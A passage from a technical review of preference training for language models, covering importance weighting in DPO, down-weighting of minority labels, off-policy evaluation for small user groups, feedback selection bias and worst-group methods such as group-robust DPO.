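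The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset. They measured calibration by the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of people who had called it offensive. Calibration was worse with both unbalanced datasets than with the representative one, and it worsened as the two kinds of annotator differed more. With PAIR, calibration was about as good as with the representative dataset.

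The accuracy of yes-or-no predictions hardly differed between the datasets, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed both the harm and the repair. Calibration is the more relevant result here because DPO depends on the probability itself, turning the share of labels for an answer into the odds of writing it.

PAIR did not help with hate speech, which was marked in only 16.7 per cent of the labels. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation, and the design may explain much of it. Suppose nobody had called a tweet hateful and the simulated difference was 20 points. The lenient annotators stay at zero, since a probability can't go lower, and the strict ones rise to 20 per cent, so the simulated population averages 10 per cent. The researchers seem to have scored models against the original zero, so a model that had learned the simulated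 population perfectly would look wrong. On ambiguous tweets, where this can't happen, PAIR appeared to help with hate speech too.

The simulation favors the method in one respect, because group membership was the only cause of differences between annotators and the researchers knew everyone's group. Weighting reduces bias only if the characteristic used for the weights is related to the labels. If M and N had the same proportion of men and women, balancing the log by gender would not change A's share of the labels. Demographics explain little of most people's taste in answers, so a developer could balance age, gender and country and still miss the characteristic that affects the labels.

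### Do the weights survive training?

Even correct importance weights may lose their effect in a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After many passes through the data, the effect had mostly disappeared. Networks trained with very different class weights classified images the same way about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

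DPO uses the same kind of loss. For a preference pair with one label, the loss is $-w\log\sigma(h)$, where $h$ is the fitted reward difference in favour of the winning answer. The loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, whatever the weight $w$. In a simple model that can adjust each pair separately, a pair with weight 5 reaches any given $h$ about nine times sooner than a pair with weight 0.56, but $h$ grows without limit for both. β doesn't prevent this, because it only sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given $h$.

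In a real network, pairs share parameters, so the effect of weighting depends on which overall solution training reaches. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation of why the effect of the weights fades during training. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains the linear case. If a linear classifier can get every training example right, long training leads it to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Weighting an example by 5 is like repeating it five times, and copies in the same place don't move that boundary.

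This argument holds only if the model can satisfy every label, which it can't when people disagree about the same pair, as in the two-group example. The loss then has its minimum at a finite $h$ that depends on the weights, however long training lasts. The weights' effect may fade in logs where each pair has only one label. A large enough network can then memorise N's choices on N's pairs and M's choices on M's, so the weights no longer determine how it trades off one group's choices against the other's.

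Preference training usually stops long before that point. Zhou and colleagues trained for one or two passes over the data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. The negative margins that Yao and colleagues found for minority preferences also suggest that DPO had not fitted every label in their data, so weights could still have had an effect.

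Developers have other reasons to stop training early. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO and WPO gave worse summaries with longer training, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of DPO. Group weights are therefore likely to work in an ordinary short run, but this is an inference because the experiments on fading used classifiers.

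Early stopping makes the strength of the correction depend on when training ends. Penalising large network parameters (L2 regularisation) also preserves some of the effect, but how much depends on the size of the penalty. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't help. Byrd and Lipton object that the stopping time and penalty size have no obvious connection to the imbalance a developer wants to correct. A weight of 5 might therefore act like a weight of 3 in one run and 1.5 in another.

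Removing examples worked differently from weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weights did not undo the shift. Discarding some of M's labels could therefore be safer than weighting if training is long, even though it leaves a smaller effective sample.

Wang and colleagues propose changing the loss instead. The logistic loss shrinks exponentially once the model gets an example right by a comfortable margin. Their loss shrinks more slowly, so heavily weighted examples keep their influence. On two image datasets, it improved test accuracy by up to 9 per cent over the weighted logistic loss. In their theoretical analysis, suitable weights were roughly the cube of the usual ones, so a nine-to-one imbalance would call for a relative weight of about 729 instead of 9. It would be reckless to use a weight of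 729 with the ordinary DPO loss and a short training run, where a weight of 9 probably still works.

### Who pays for the correction?

When groups disagree and the model can't tell them apart, giving one group more weight means giving another less. In the example, correcting the shares gives M's half of the users an answer they like 1 unit less and N's half an answer they like 10 units more. Most people would accept that trade, but the correction depends on knowing the population shares. If N really made up 5 per cent of the users and the developer believed the share was 50 per cent, the weights would make B win even though A had the higher average reward.

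Small groups that the weights ignore can lose influence too. Suppose blind users with university degrees make up 2 per cent of users and supply 2 per cent of the labels, so they are fairly represented. If the developer weights only by schooling, these users fall into M and each of their labels counts 0.56 times. Their share of the weighted log then drops to 1.1 per cent.

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulations to show how a different kind of weight can move errors onto a small group. Their classifiers predicted whether a person had a condition such as an illness. The weights, a standard method in fairness research, make group and outcome statistically independent in the training data, so if the condition is more common than average in a group, each of that group's cases counts for less.

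The researchers simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each combination of group size and prevalence. In one combination, a minority made up 20 per cent of people, and 13.5 per cent of its members had the condition, compared with 10 per cent of the majority. With a standard statistical model, reweighting raised the share of minority cases that were missed from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. When the majority had the higher prevalence, the share of its cases that were missed rose by only 2 points.

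About three-quarters of the narrowing in the gap between the groups came from the minority doing worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. All six types of classifier showed the same pattern, though its size varied somewhat. The minority is harmed more because the weights pull each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which is already close to the majority's rate.

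Reweighting reduced the share of missed cases by 11.2 percentage points in a minority with fewer cases than average. It could also help a group whose cases doctors often fail to record, because the data would understate how common the condition is in that group. The simulations did not test this because they assumed accurate records.

The ratio $q_g/p_g$ doesn't have this particular flaw, because it doesn't change the mix of labels within each group. Applying the fairness weights to preference data would be a serious mistake. In the two-group log, they would give each label for A from a member of N a weight of about 14,500, so both groups would appear to choose A 65.8 per cent of the time. A's overall share would stay the same, but the weighted data would no longer show that N wants something different. Ionescu and colleagues advise checking each group's errors before and after weighting,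 and this advice applies to both kinds of weight.

### When minority labels count for less

Some methods weight in the opposite direction. They treat labels that contradict the general pattern as probable mistakes and reduce their influence. This can improve the model, because annotators do misread questions and press the wrong button. But a member of N who picks B also contradicts the general pattern, so these methods can also reduce the influence of real preferences.

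*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Minority-Aware Adaptive DPO for image generators. The paper defines "minority samples" to include both errors and "valid but niche preferences", and makes no attempt to separate the two. In one of its examples, 18 of 25 people preferred one picture and 7 preferred the other, and those 7 choices are unlikely to be mistakes.

The method compares each label with the judgements of several copies of the model saved during training. A pair gets a high minority score if the copies disagree with the label and their judgements also vary a lot. Pairs with higher scores count less. The training also pushes the model to be more confident about the remaining pairs.

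In a test with 20 per cent of the labels flipped at random, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.00 on an automatic measure of image quality after training with ordinary DPO, and 0.34 with the new method. With the original labels, the scores were 0.16 and 0.43. The method resists random errors, but random flips are a poor model of dissent, which follows a pattern. An automatic measure of general appeal also can't show whether people with unusual tastes got worse pictures.

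If such a method halved the weight of every label for B in the two-group log, A's share would rise from 66 to 79 per cent. N would lose influence both because the log has too few of its members and because training would give their labels less weight.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) goes further and allows labels to be reversed. Each pair has a reliability between 0 and 1. At 1, DPO uses the label as usual, at 0.5 it ignores the label, and at 0 it trains on the opposite choice. The method first fits ordinary DPO, then lowers the reliability of labels that the fitted model strongly contradicts, and repeats. The language model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent. It even exceeded the win rate of DPO trained on the original labels, which suggests that the method also overrode some genuine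 choices, which may have included both mistakes and dissent.

Luo and colleagues also prove how little one label can reveal. Suppose we know that the true reward difference for a pair is $d$, and that a flipped label is as likely as an honest one. The best possible test for a flip is then wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

For a difference of 1 unit, like M's preference for A, the error rate is 27 per cent. Identifying every flip in a large log requires differences greater than roughly the natural logarithm of the number of pairs, which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs, and few everyday preferences are that strong.

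The proof assumes that each pair has one true preference. If there are two groups, a large $d$ raises the test's confidence but doesn't make it correct about N. A model that has learned that most people strongly prefer A will classify N's choice of B as almost certainly a flipped label.

Asking the same person more than once can help distinguish mistakes from dissent. In the two-group log, only 29 per cent of the labels for B come from N, because members of M pick B about a quarter of the time. If someone judges the same pair twice and picks B both times, the chance that they belong to N rises to 61 per cent. If they pick B three times out of three, it rises to 85 per cent. Asking similar questions instead would do the same with less risk that people remember their earlier answer. Someone who picks the plain answer about a medicine, a tax form and a lease probably prefers plain answers.

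Other people's labels can also help distinguish dissent from carelessness, because dissent tends to cluster among people with something in common, while careless errors should be scattered across annotators and topics. Both checks require a log that records which labels came from the same person, and the second works best if several people judge each pair.

Consistency doesn't prove that a label should keep its weight. An annotator who doesn't know the correct dose of a medicine may consistently prefer the answer with the wrong dose. Asking annotators for a short reason would often reveal such mistakes. Researchers could then exclude labels based on a mistaken belief about the dose while still counting those from annotators who couldn't follow the other answer.

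## Can logged feedback show how well a new model serves a small group?

Before replacing a model, a developer can estimate how people would react to the new one by applying importance weights to their recorded reactions to the old model's answers. This method, called off-policy evaluation, costs far less than a live trial and doesn't expose users to bad answers from the new model. Old data can predict reactions well for users as a whole. Meta, for example, used past clicks to predict the rate of heart reactions in live tests. But averages can hide harm to a small group, so the developer needs a separate estimate for that group.

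### Four estimators

Suppose members of N have rated $n$ of the old model's answers, and let $f_i$ be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Importance sampling weights each rating by how much more likely the new model π is to write that answer than the logging policy μ:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

The estimate is right on average if the developer knows both models' probabilities and the logging policy had some chance of writing every answer the new model might write (overlap between the two models' answers). Any single estimate can still be far off, and can even exceed 100 per cent. Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 per cent but introduces a small bias. Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet (2017), in *A comparative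 study of counterfactual estimators*, describe conditions under which each version is a poor choice.

The direct method uses no weights. The new model answers a set of $K$ prompts, and a reward model or judging model predicts the chance $\hat f$ that each answer gets a thumbs-up. The predictions have to be right for this group and for the new answers. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and corrects them with their weighted errors on the logged answers. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, give a version for language models:

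$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f(x_k,\tilde y_k) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(f_i - \hat f(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $\tilde y_k$ is the new model's answer to prompt $x_k$. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

To compare the methods on the medicine question, suppose members of N approve of 80 per cent of plain answers and 20 per cent of technical ones. The old model wrote plain answers 20 per cent of the time and the new one will write them 60 per cent of the time, so N's true approval rate for the new model is 56 per cent. Each plain answer in the log gets a weight of 3 and each technical one 0.5. The reward model has learned mostly from M, whose members approve of 70 per cent of plain answers and 80 per cent of technical ones.

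The table compares two logs of 50 ratings from N. One has the expected 10 plain answers and the other happens to have 15. In both, N's members approve of plain and technical answers at exactly their true rates.

| Method | Estimate with 10 plain answers | Estimate with 15 plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 56% | 79% |
| Self-normalised | 56% | 63% |
| Direct | 74% | 74% |
| Doubly robust | 56% | 62% |
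| Importance sampling with μ estimated from the log | 56% | 56% |

About 6 per cent of logs would contain 15 or more plain answers. The direct method's estimate is 18 points too high in both cases because it predicts M's reactions.

The last row replaces the logging policy's true probabilities with the frequencies in the log, which removes the error caused by the surplus of plain answers. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that this often reduces error in small simulated worlds and robot-control tasks, even when the true probabilities are available. Counting works here because there are only two answers. In a log of long texts, almost every answer appears only once, so a developer would have to fit a model of the logging policy. Hanna and colleagues warn that fitting that model too closely to the log can make the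 estimate very noisy.

### Why long answers are hard to weight

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its importance weight is the product of the per-token ratios between the new model's probabilities and the old model's. If that ratio is 1.02 for each of 200 tokens, the weight is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52. For another answer of the same length with a ratio of 0.98, the weight is about 0.018, so a difference of 4 per cent per token makes the first answer's rating count about 3,000 times as much as the second's.

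In real data, the ratio varies from token to token within an answer. Suppose its logarithm varies independently at each token, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The weights still average 1 in theory, but after 200 tokens half of the answers have a weight below about 0.1, and a few have very large weights. 1,000 ratings then have an effective sample size of about 11.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this also weakens the doubly robust estimator. When nearly all the weights in a log are close to zero, the correction almost disappears and leaves the direct method's error in place. In the rare logs with a huge weight, the estimate jumps. Companies that offer their models only through an interface often don't reveal token probabilities, so outsiders can't compute the weights. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) describes a compromise for tasks with many steps, weighting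 only the beginning of each sequence. It notes that short beginnings give a stable but biased estimate, while weighting the whole sequence gives an unbiased but unstable one.

An estimator that is right on average can also pick the worse of two models most of the time. Suppose the old model wrote plain answers only 1 per cent of the time and the new model will always write them, which would raise N's approval from about 21 to 80 per cent. A log of 50 ratings from N has a 67 per cent chance of containing no plain answer with a thumbs-up, in which case importance sampling estimates the new model's approval at zero. A single approved plain answer would have a weight of 100 and put the estimate at 200 per cent. Over many logs the estimates average to the correct 80 per cent, but a developer has only one log, and about two times in three the developer would keep the worse model. The methods are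 therefore most likely to reject a new model when it differs most from the old one, and a model that met N's needs would differ a lot.

### How much can 50 ratings reveal?

Meta's users gave hearts about 0.1 per cent of the time. If people rate messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that rarely, a million messages yield 1,000 ratings. That is enough to estimate the approval rate across all users to within about 3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, assuming the rate is near one half.

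A group that makes up 5 per cent of users and rates answers as often as everyone else supplies 50 of those ratings. Before any weighting, the margin of error on its approval rate is about 14 percentage points either way. For the difference between two models with 50 ratings each, the margin is about 20 points. If weighting reduces the effective sample size to 10, the margin for one model grows to 31 points, so an estimate of 60 per cent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29 to 91 per cent. In the two-answer example above, the weights cut 50 ratings to an effective 25, even though the shift was mild and the answers weren't long.

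If the group's members react a third as often as others, they supply only about 17 ratings. A developer who checks 20 groups should also expect one to fall outside its margin by chance. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 unweighted ratings, or 7.7 million messages at these rates.

Estimates by group exist in healthcare. In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) used records from a programme for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Most of the researchers work at Waymark, the company that supplied the records. They trained a policy to choose among nine actions, such as a phone call, a home visit or no contact. The reward is negative for an adverse event and zero otherwise. The table shows their doubly robust estimates for each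 racial group, where higher values mean less harm.

| Group | Patient sequences | Estimated value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 713 | −0.127 | −0.151 to −0.107 |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 | −0.235 to −0.180 |
| Black | 430 | −0.123 | −0.153 to −0.095 |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.130 |
| Asian | 99 | −0.156 | −0.224 to −0.103 |

The interval for Asian patients is nearly three times as wide as the one for White patients. The whole interval for "Other" lies below those for Black and White patients, although Basu and colleagues write that the estimates overlap across groups. The gap could reflect how ill the patients were, so it doesn't show that the policy treats anyone worse. A fairer test compares two policies for the same group. The study compared its policy with one that imitates past decisions, and the two had the same estimated value to three decimal places in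 every group. Adverse events were rare and both policies mostly followed what staff had done, so the estimates could not have differed much.

The method also sets a separate safety threshold for each group, but groups with fewer than 200 calibration records get the overall threshold instead, so the smallest groups lose the adjustment designed for them. As a check, the researchers trained another policy with neural networks and estimated its value in several runs. The estimates ranged from −4.3 to +4.2, even though every reward was zero or negative and the true value therefore couldn't be above zero. Estimating the value of a language model's answers should be harder still, because the model chooses among vastly more than the nine actions available here.

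### When the log contains no comparable answers

If the logging policy never wrote an answer that the new model will write, the log can't show how people would react to that answer. Partial identification handles this by giving a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) split a policy's value into the part that the log can identify and the part that it can't.

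Suppose the new model will give N technical answers 60 per cent of the time and plain ones 40 per cent, and the log has no plain answers for N. With a 20 per cent approval rate, technical answers contribute 0.6 × 20, or 12 percentage points, to total approval. Plain answers could contribute from 0 to 40 points, so total approval lies between 12 and 52 per cent. This range is wide, but calculating it requires no assumption about what N would have thought of the missing answers.

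Narrowing the range requires an assumption, and Khan and colleagues assume that similar people react similarly to the same action. In a hypothetical case, N's members read at a fifth-grade level, and the old model did give plain answers to people who read at an eighth-grade level, who approved of 80 per cent of them. If approval changes by at most 5 percentage points per grade, members of N would approve of between 65 and 95 per cent of plain answers. Total approval would then be between 38 and 50 per cent.

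The 5-point limit is a judgement, and a small log may not contain enough data to show that it is wrong. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues turned a classification dataset into an artificial log and tried several limits. The fitted curve was consistent with the strictest limit 79 per cent of the time with 1,000 observations, but never with 3,000. For the looser limits, the ranges contained the true value, to within a small tolerance, 65 to 71 per cent of the time with 1,000 observations and 97 to 98 per cent with 10,000. A developer with 50 ratings from a group therefore cannot check the limit or trust the ends of the range.

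Another approach treats similar answers as interchangeable. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses clicks to learn which instructions to give a language model for each user. Importance sampling would require the old system to have had some chance of choosing every instruction the new one might choose. The paper instead weights groups of similar answers, so the old system only needs to have produced something close to each new answer.

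This reduces the weights' variance, but the result depends on what counts as similar. If one answer about a medicine uses technical words and another gives the same advice in plain words, a measure based on meaning could treat them as nearly identical. N's low opinion of the technical answer would then lower the estimate for the plain one. No one has tested this case, but it follows from how the method shares feedback between similar answers.

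### Recent estimators for language models

According to Xiang and colleagues, Bhargava and colleagues had formulated off-policy evaluation for logged human feedback by 2024, with an emphasis on ranking models. Two later methods are designed to give more precise estimates.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the doubly robust estimator to preference pairs. They estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answer to one from the reference model, which also wrote the logged answers. For a pair $y_1, y_2$, let $z$ be 1 if the first answer won and 0 otherwise, let $\hat g(x,y,y')$ be the predicted chance that $y$ beats $y'$, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the two answers' importance weights. Each pair contributes

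$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \frac{w_1-w_2}{2}\big[z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big]$$

The first term is the direct method's prediction. The second term raises the estimate when the answer the new model favours won more often than predicted, and lowers it when that answer won less often. The estimator doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. Its bias depends on the product of two errors, one in the predicted preferences and one in the reference model's probabilities, so it is zero if either error is zero.

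The researchers tested this on generated film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The new model's true win rate was 68.1 per cent. When they used random numbers for the predicted preferences and the wrong reference model, the error barely shrank after 800 pairs. Correcting either one reduced the error substantially, and correcting both brought it close to zero at 1,500 pairs.

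Xu and colleagues also use the estimate as a training objective, with the usual penalty for departing from the reference model. They cap very large weights to keep training stable. On a summarisation task, with GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting model had win rates of 57.5 to 98.5 per cent against models trained with seven variants of DPO. On dialogue, the version that used the Bradley-Terry model for its predictions did about as well as DPO.

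Even a perfect estimate of this kind can hide a small group's preferences, because the predicted preference depends on the prompt and the answers but not on the person. In the two-group log, suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and the new model always writes A. If identical answers count as half a win for each model, people in the log would prefer the new model 58 per cent of the time, but N would prefer it only 25 per cent of the time. To estimate N's figure separately, the method would need a log that records which labels came from N.

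OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, avoids probability ratios. It starts with human ratings of an old model's answers and a larger set of unrated answers from the new model. It converts every prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then weights the rated answers so that, as a whole, they lie as close as possible to the new model's answers. Small language models score all the answers, and the method uses the weighted difference between their scores and the human ratings to correct its final estimate.

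The researchers tested OTROPE on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of models' answers. They estimated GPT-4's win rate from votes on other models' answers, using a majority vote among small judging models. OTROPE was off by 2.9 points on average, the doubly robust estimator by 13.0, and plain importance sampling by 41.4. A much larger judging model on its own was off by 15.3. The competing methods had to use approximate weights because the token probabilities weren't available.

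The advantage was smaller in harder conditions. With 800 human ratings and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the new model, OTROPE's error was 8.3 points and the doubly robust estimator's was 9.1. When the researchers replaced the representation of meaning with simple word counts, OTROPE's error for GPT-4 rose from 2.9 to 11.4 points, slightly above the doubly robust estimator's 10.5. This increase suggests that the choice of representation can matter a lot, although the researchers describe the method as reasonably robust to it.

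Neither study reports its main results by group of users. OTROPE's mathematics relies on a "golden rater" who gives each answer one correct rating, which rules out disagreement between groups. A developer could run the method on N's ratings alone, but collecting 800 of them from a group that makes up 5 per cent of users would take 16 million messages at Meta's rate of feedback.

### When users choose the model

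All these estimators assume that the people who rated an answer are like the others who might have received it. This assumption often fails when users can choose between models. Suppose M and N each make up half the users, and one product offers a technical model and a plain one. Members of M choose the technical model, members of N choose the plain one, and each group approves of 80 per cent of the answers it receives. The two models look equally good in the log. If the developer assigned models at random, approval would be 50 per cent for the technical model and 75 per cent for the plain one, because N dislikes technical answers much more than M dislikes plain ones.

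Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how a small experiment can solve this problem. The developer assigns models at random to a few users and collects their ratings. It also replays stored prompts through each candidate model to see what the model would have written. If $\bar f_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y)$ is the average rating in the experiment for answer $y$ in context $x$, the value of model $a$ in that context is

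$$V(a\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim a(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\bar f_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y)\big]$$

The formula doesn't include the large log of self-selected users. The log can make the estimate of $\bar f_{\mathrm{exp}}$ more precise, but collecting more of this data can't replace the experiment.

The proof rests on several assumptions besides random assignment. Replays must reproduce what the model would write, and the experiment must cover the kinds of answers that appear in them. A given user in a given situation must rate an answer the same way in the experiment as in normal use. The user's private circumstances must influence the answer only through the recorded context. This limits the result to a single prompt and reply, because in a longer conversation people steer the model with each message, guided by the same tastes that shape their ratings. To estimate an average for all users, the prompts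 in the experiment must also match those of the target population.

How well the formula works for a small group depends on what the recorded context includes. If M and N send the same question and the developer can't tell them apart, the formula gives their average rating, and the experiment removes the bias without showing that N is badly served. If the context includes group membership, the formula works for N, but the ratings have to come from N's own members. In an experiment with 200 people, a group that makes up 5 per cent of users would contribute about 10 people.

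Jin and Syrgkanis tested different ways of combining logged and experimental ratings on 48 news articles with summaries from 20 models. A language model scored the summaries, and the researchers constructed four types of reader who care about different qualities. They measured how far each method's recommended summary fell short of the best one. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ratings, the best methods that used the log had an average shortfall of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. All the results are averages over the four types of reader, so they don't show whether one type got worse recommendations.

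When the method used only the experiment, the doubly robust correction roughly doubled the error in each model's estimated value, from 0.084 to 0.161. Random assignment among 20 models means only one rating in 20 concerns any given model, and the correction gives each of those ratings a weight of 20. The correction removes bias in theory, but in a small experiment the noise this adds can outweigh the benefit.

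### When users choose whether to respond

Random assignment of models doesn't help if people still decide whether to rate the answer. Suppose members of N receive 1,000 messages and give 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. If people rate 5 per cent of messages whether or not they are satisfied, N is satisfied with 40 per cent of the messages. But N could be satisfied with 80 per cent if dissatisfied people respond six times as often, because rating 2.5 per cent of satisfactory messages and 15 per cent of unsatisfactory ones gives the same counts. The two counts in the log aren't enough to determine three unknowns, the satisfaction rate and the two response rates.

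Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), of the technology company Cisco, propose in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* to fill the gap with outside knowledge about how people use feedback buttons. They took about 10,000 answers from a public dataset and treated those with a high GPT-4 score as satisfactory, which gave a true satisfaction rate of 62.5 per cent. They then sorted the prompts into 18 topics and simulated who would click. Dissatisfied users were more likely to respond, and both the response rate and the size of this difference varied by topic. The correction starts from a rough assumption that satisfied users respond about 7 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, then adjusts both figures to the data.

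| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Error of the raw average, in points | Error after correction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The abstract puts the raw average's error at 25 to 43 points, but in the results the error is only 2.5 points when satisfaction doesn't affect the response rate. In that case the correction makes the estimate worse, because it adjusts for a bias that isn't there. When self-selection is strong, the correction removes most of the error. Adjusting only for differences between topics helps much less, leaving an error of about 25 points at a ratio of 10.

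The test conditions favoured the correction. The simulated response rates for satisfied users averaged 7 per cent, and the method's assumed rates were centred on the same value. At a ratio of 10, about 17 per cent of messages got feedback, compared with 0.1 per cent for Meta's hearts. Even so, the typical 95 per cent interval for overall satisfaction was 40 points wide. All 50 intervals in a repeated test contained the true value, so they did not understate the uncertainty, but intervals that wide would rarely help a developer choose between two models.

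The simulation divides messages by topic and doesn't include demographic groups. To use the correction for N, a developer would need to know how likely N's members are to respond when they are satisfied and when they aren't. The figures for all users could be badly wrong for N if its members rarely complain or don't know what the button does. The method also pulls estimates for topics with little feedback towards the overall average. This is sensible when the topics are similar, but applying it to groups would make a badly served group with few ratings look closer to average.

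Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking the estimate against a small set of answers that people have rated independently. For a small group, the simplest way to build this set is to choose members at random, show them the new model's answers and ask what they think. About 385 people would give a margin of error of 5 points, whatever the group's share of users, and the answers would not need weights. Some people will decline, so the sample can still be partly self-selected, but the developer would know how many people it had asked and could follow up with those who didn't reply.

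## Does training for the worst-served group help?

Importance weights require a developer to know what share of the users each group makes up. A developer who doesn't know this, or who thinks a group should not lose out merely for being small, can change the aim of training instead. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over the whole log. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest one:

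$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the DPO loss averaged over group $g$'s own pairs, so a group counts the same whatever its share of the log.

On the medicine question, this aim produces a stalemate. Let $h$ be the fitted reward difference in favour of A, and $s_g$ the fraction of group $g$ that picks A. The two groups' losses then differ by

$$\mathcal{L}_M - \mathcal{L}_N = (s_N - s_M)\,h$$

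Members of M pick A 73 per cent of the time, and members of N almost never do. N has the higher loss when $h$ is positive, and M does when $h$ is negative. The largest loss is therefore lowest at $h = 0$, where the model writes A and B as often as the reference model does. If the reference model is neutral, the trained model writes A half the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under ordinary DPO. The largest loss is lowest at $h = 0$ whenever most of one group prefers A and most of the other prefers B, however small either group is and however strong its preference.

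The even split helps readers in N, but its effect on the average user depends on how many of them there are. Compared with always writing A, members of M lose half a unit of reward on average and members of N gain five units. The average user gains 2.25 units if N is half of the users, but loses about 0.45 if N is 1 per cent.

### How group-robust DPO works

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, turned this aim into a training algorithm, group-robust DPO. Each group has a weight $\alpha_g$, and the weights sum to one. The algorithm repeats four steps:

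1. Pick a group at random, with probability equal to its log share $p_g$, and take one of its preference pairs.
2. Compute the DPO loss ℓ on that pair and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell/p_g}$, where η controls how fast the weights move.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one again.
4. Update the model on the pair, multiplying the update by $\alpha_g/p_g$.

Dividing by $p_g$ compensates for how rarely a small group is drawn. Suppose η is 0.1 in the two-group log. At the start, every pair has a loss of 0.69 because the model and its reference are identical. One pair from N doubles N's weight, while one pair from M raises M's weight by 8 per cent. M is drawn nine times as often, so both weights double over ten typical draws and the rescaling cancels the change. Once the model begins to favour A, N's loss exceeds M's and N's weight rises. The weights balance at 68.4 per cent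 for M and 31.6 per cent for N, where the weighted labels split evenly between A and B.

Ramesh and colleagues also put the user's group in the prompt, so the model can give A to members of M and B to members of N, and the groups no longer conflict. They prove that maximising the worst group's reward then has the same ideal solution as the ordinary objective. The weights matter only because real models have limited capacity, data and training time, and some groups' preferences are harder to learn.

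The simulations, which used 300 artificial preference pairs from two groups, fit this reading. When the groups differed only in size, group-robust DPO was slightly better for the worst-off group than fixed weights that corrected for size. Its advantage was much larger when one group's preferences were also harder to learn, a difference the fixed weights did not correct for.

To test on real opinions, the researchers used answers from five countries in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions: Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The prompt named the country, the winning answer was the country's most popular option, and the losing answer was another option picked at random. They tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without group weights, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Over five runs, the weighted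 version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country, and a smaller gap between countries.

The algorithm increased the weight on the second and fifth countries, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order above. Japan had the most data, and China, which had the least, was not among the worst off. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the poor results to the base model, which already did badly on those two countries before preference training. The algorithm therefore seems to have corrected for a difference in difficulty more than for a shortage of labels. The task was also narrow, since the model only had to pick a letter such as A or B. China's test set, a tenth of its data, has about 31 questions.

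### A separate reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the same principle to reinforcement learning. They fit a separate reward $r_g$ for each group and train the language model to maximise the lowest:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

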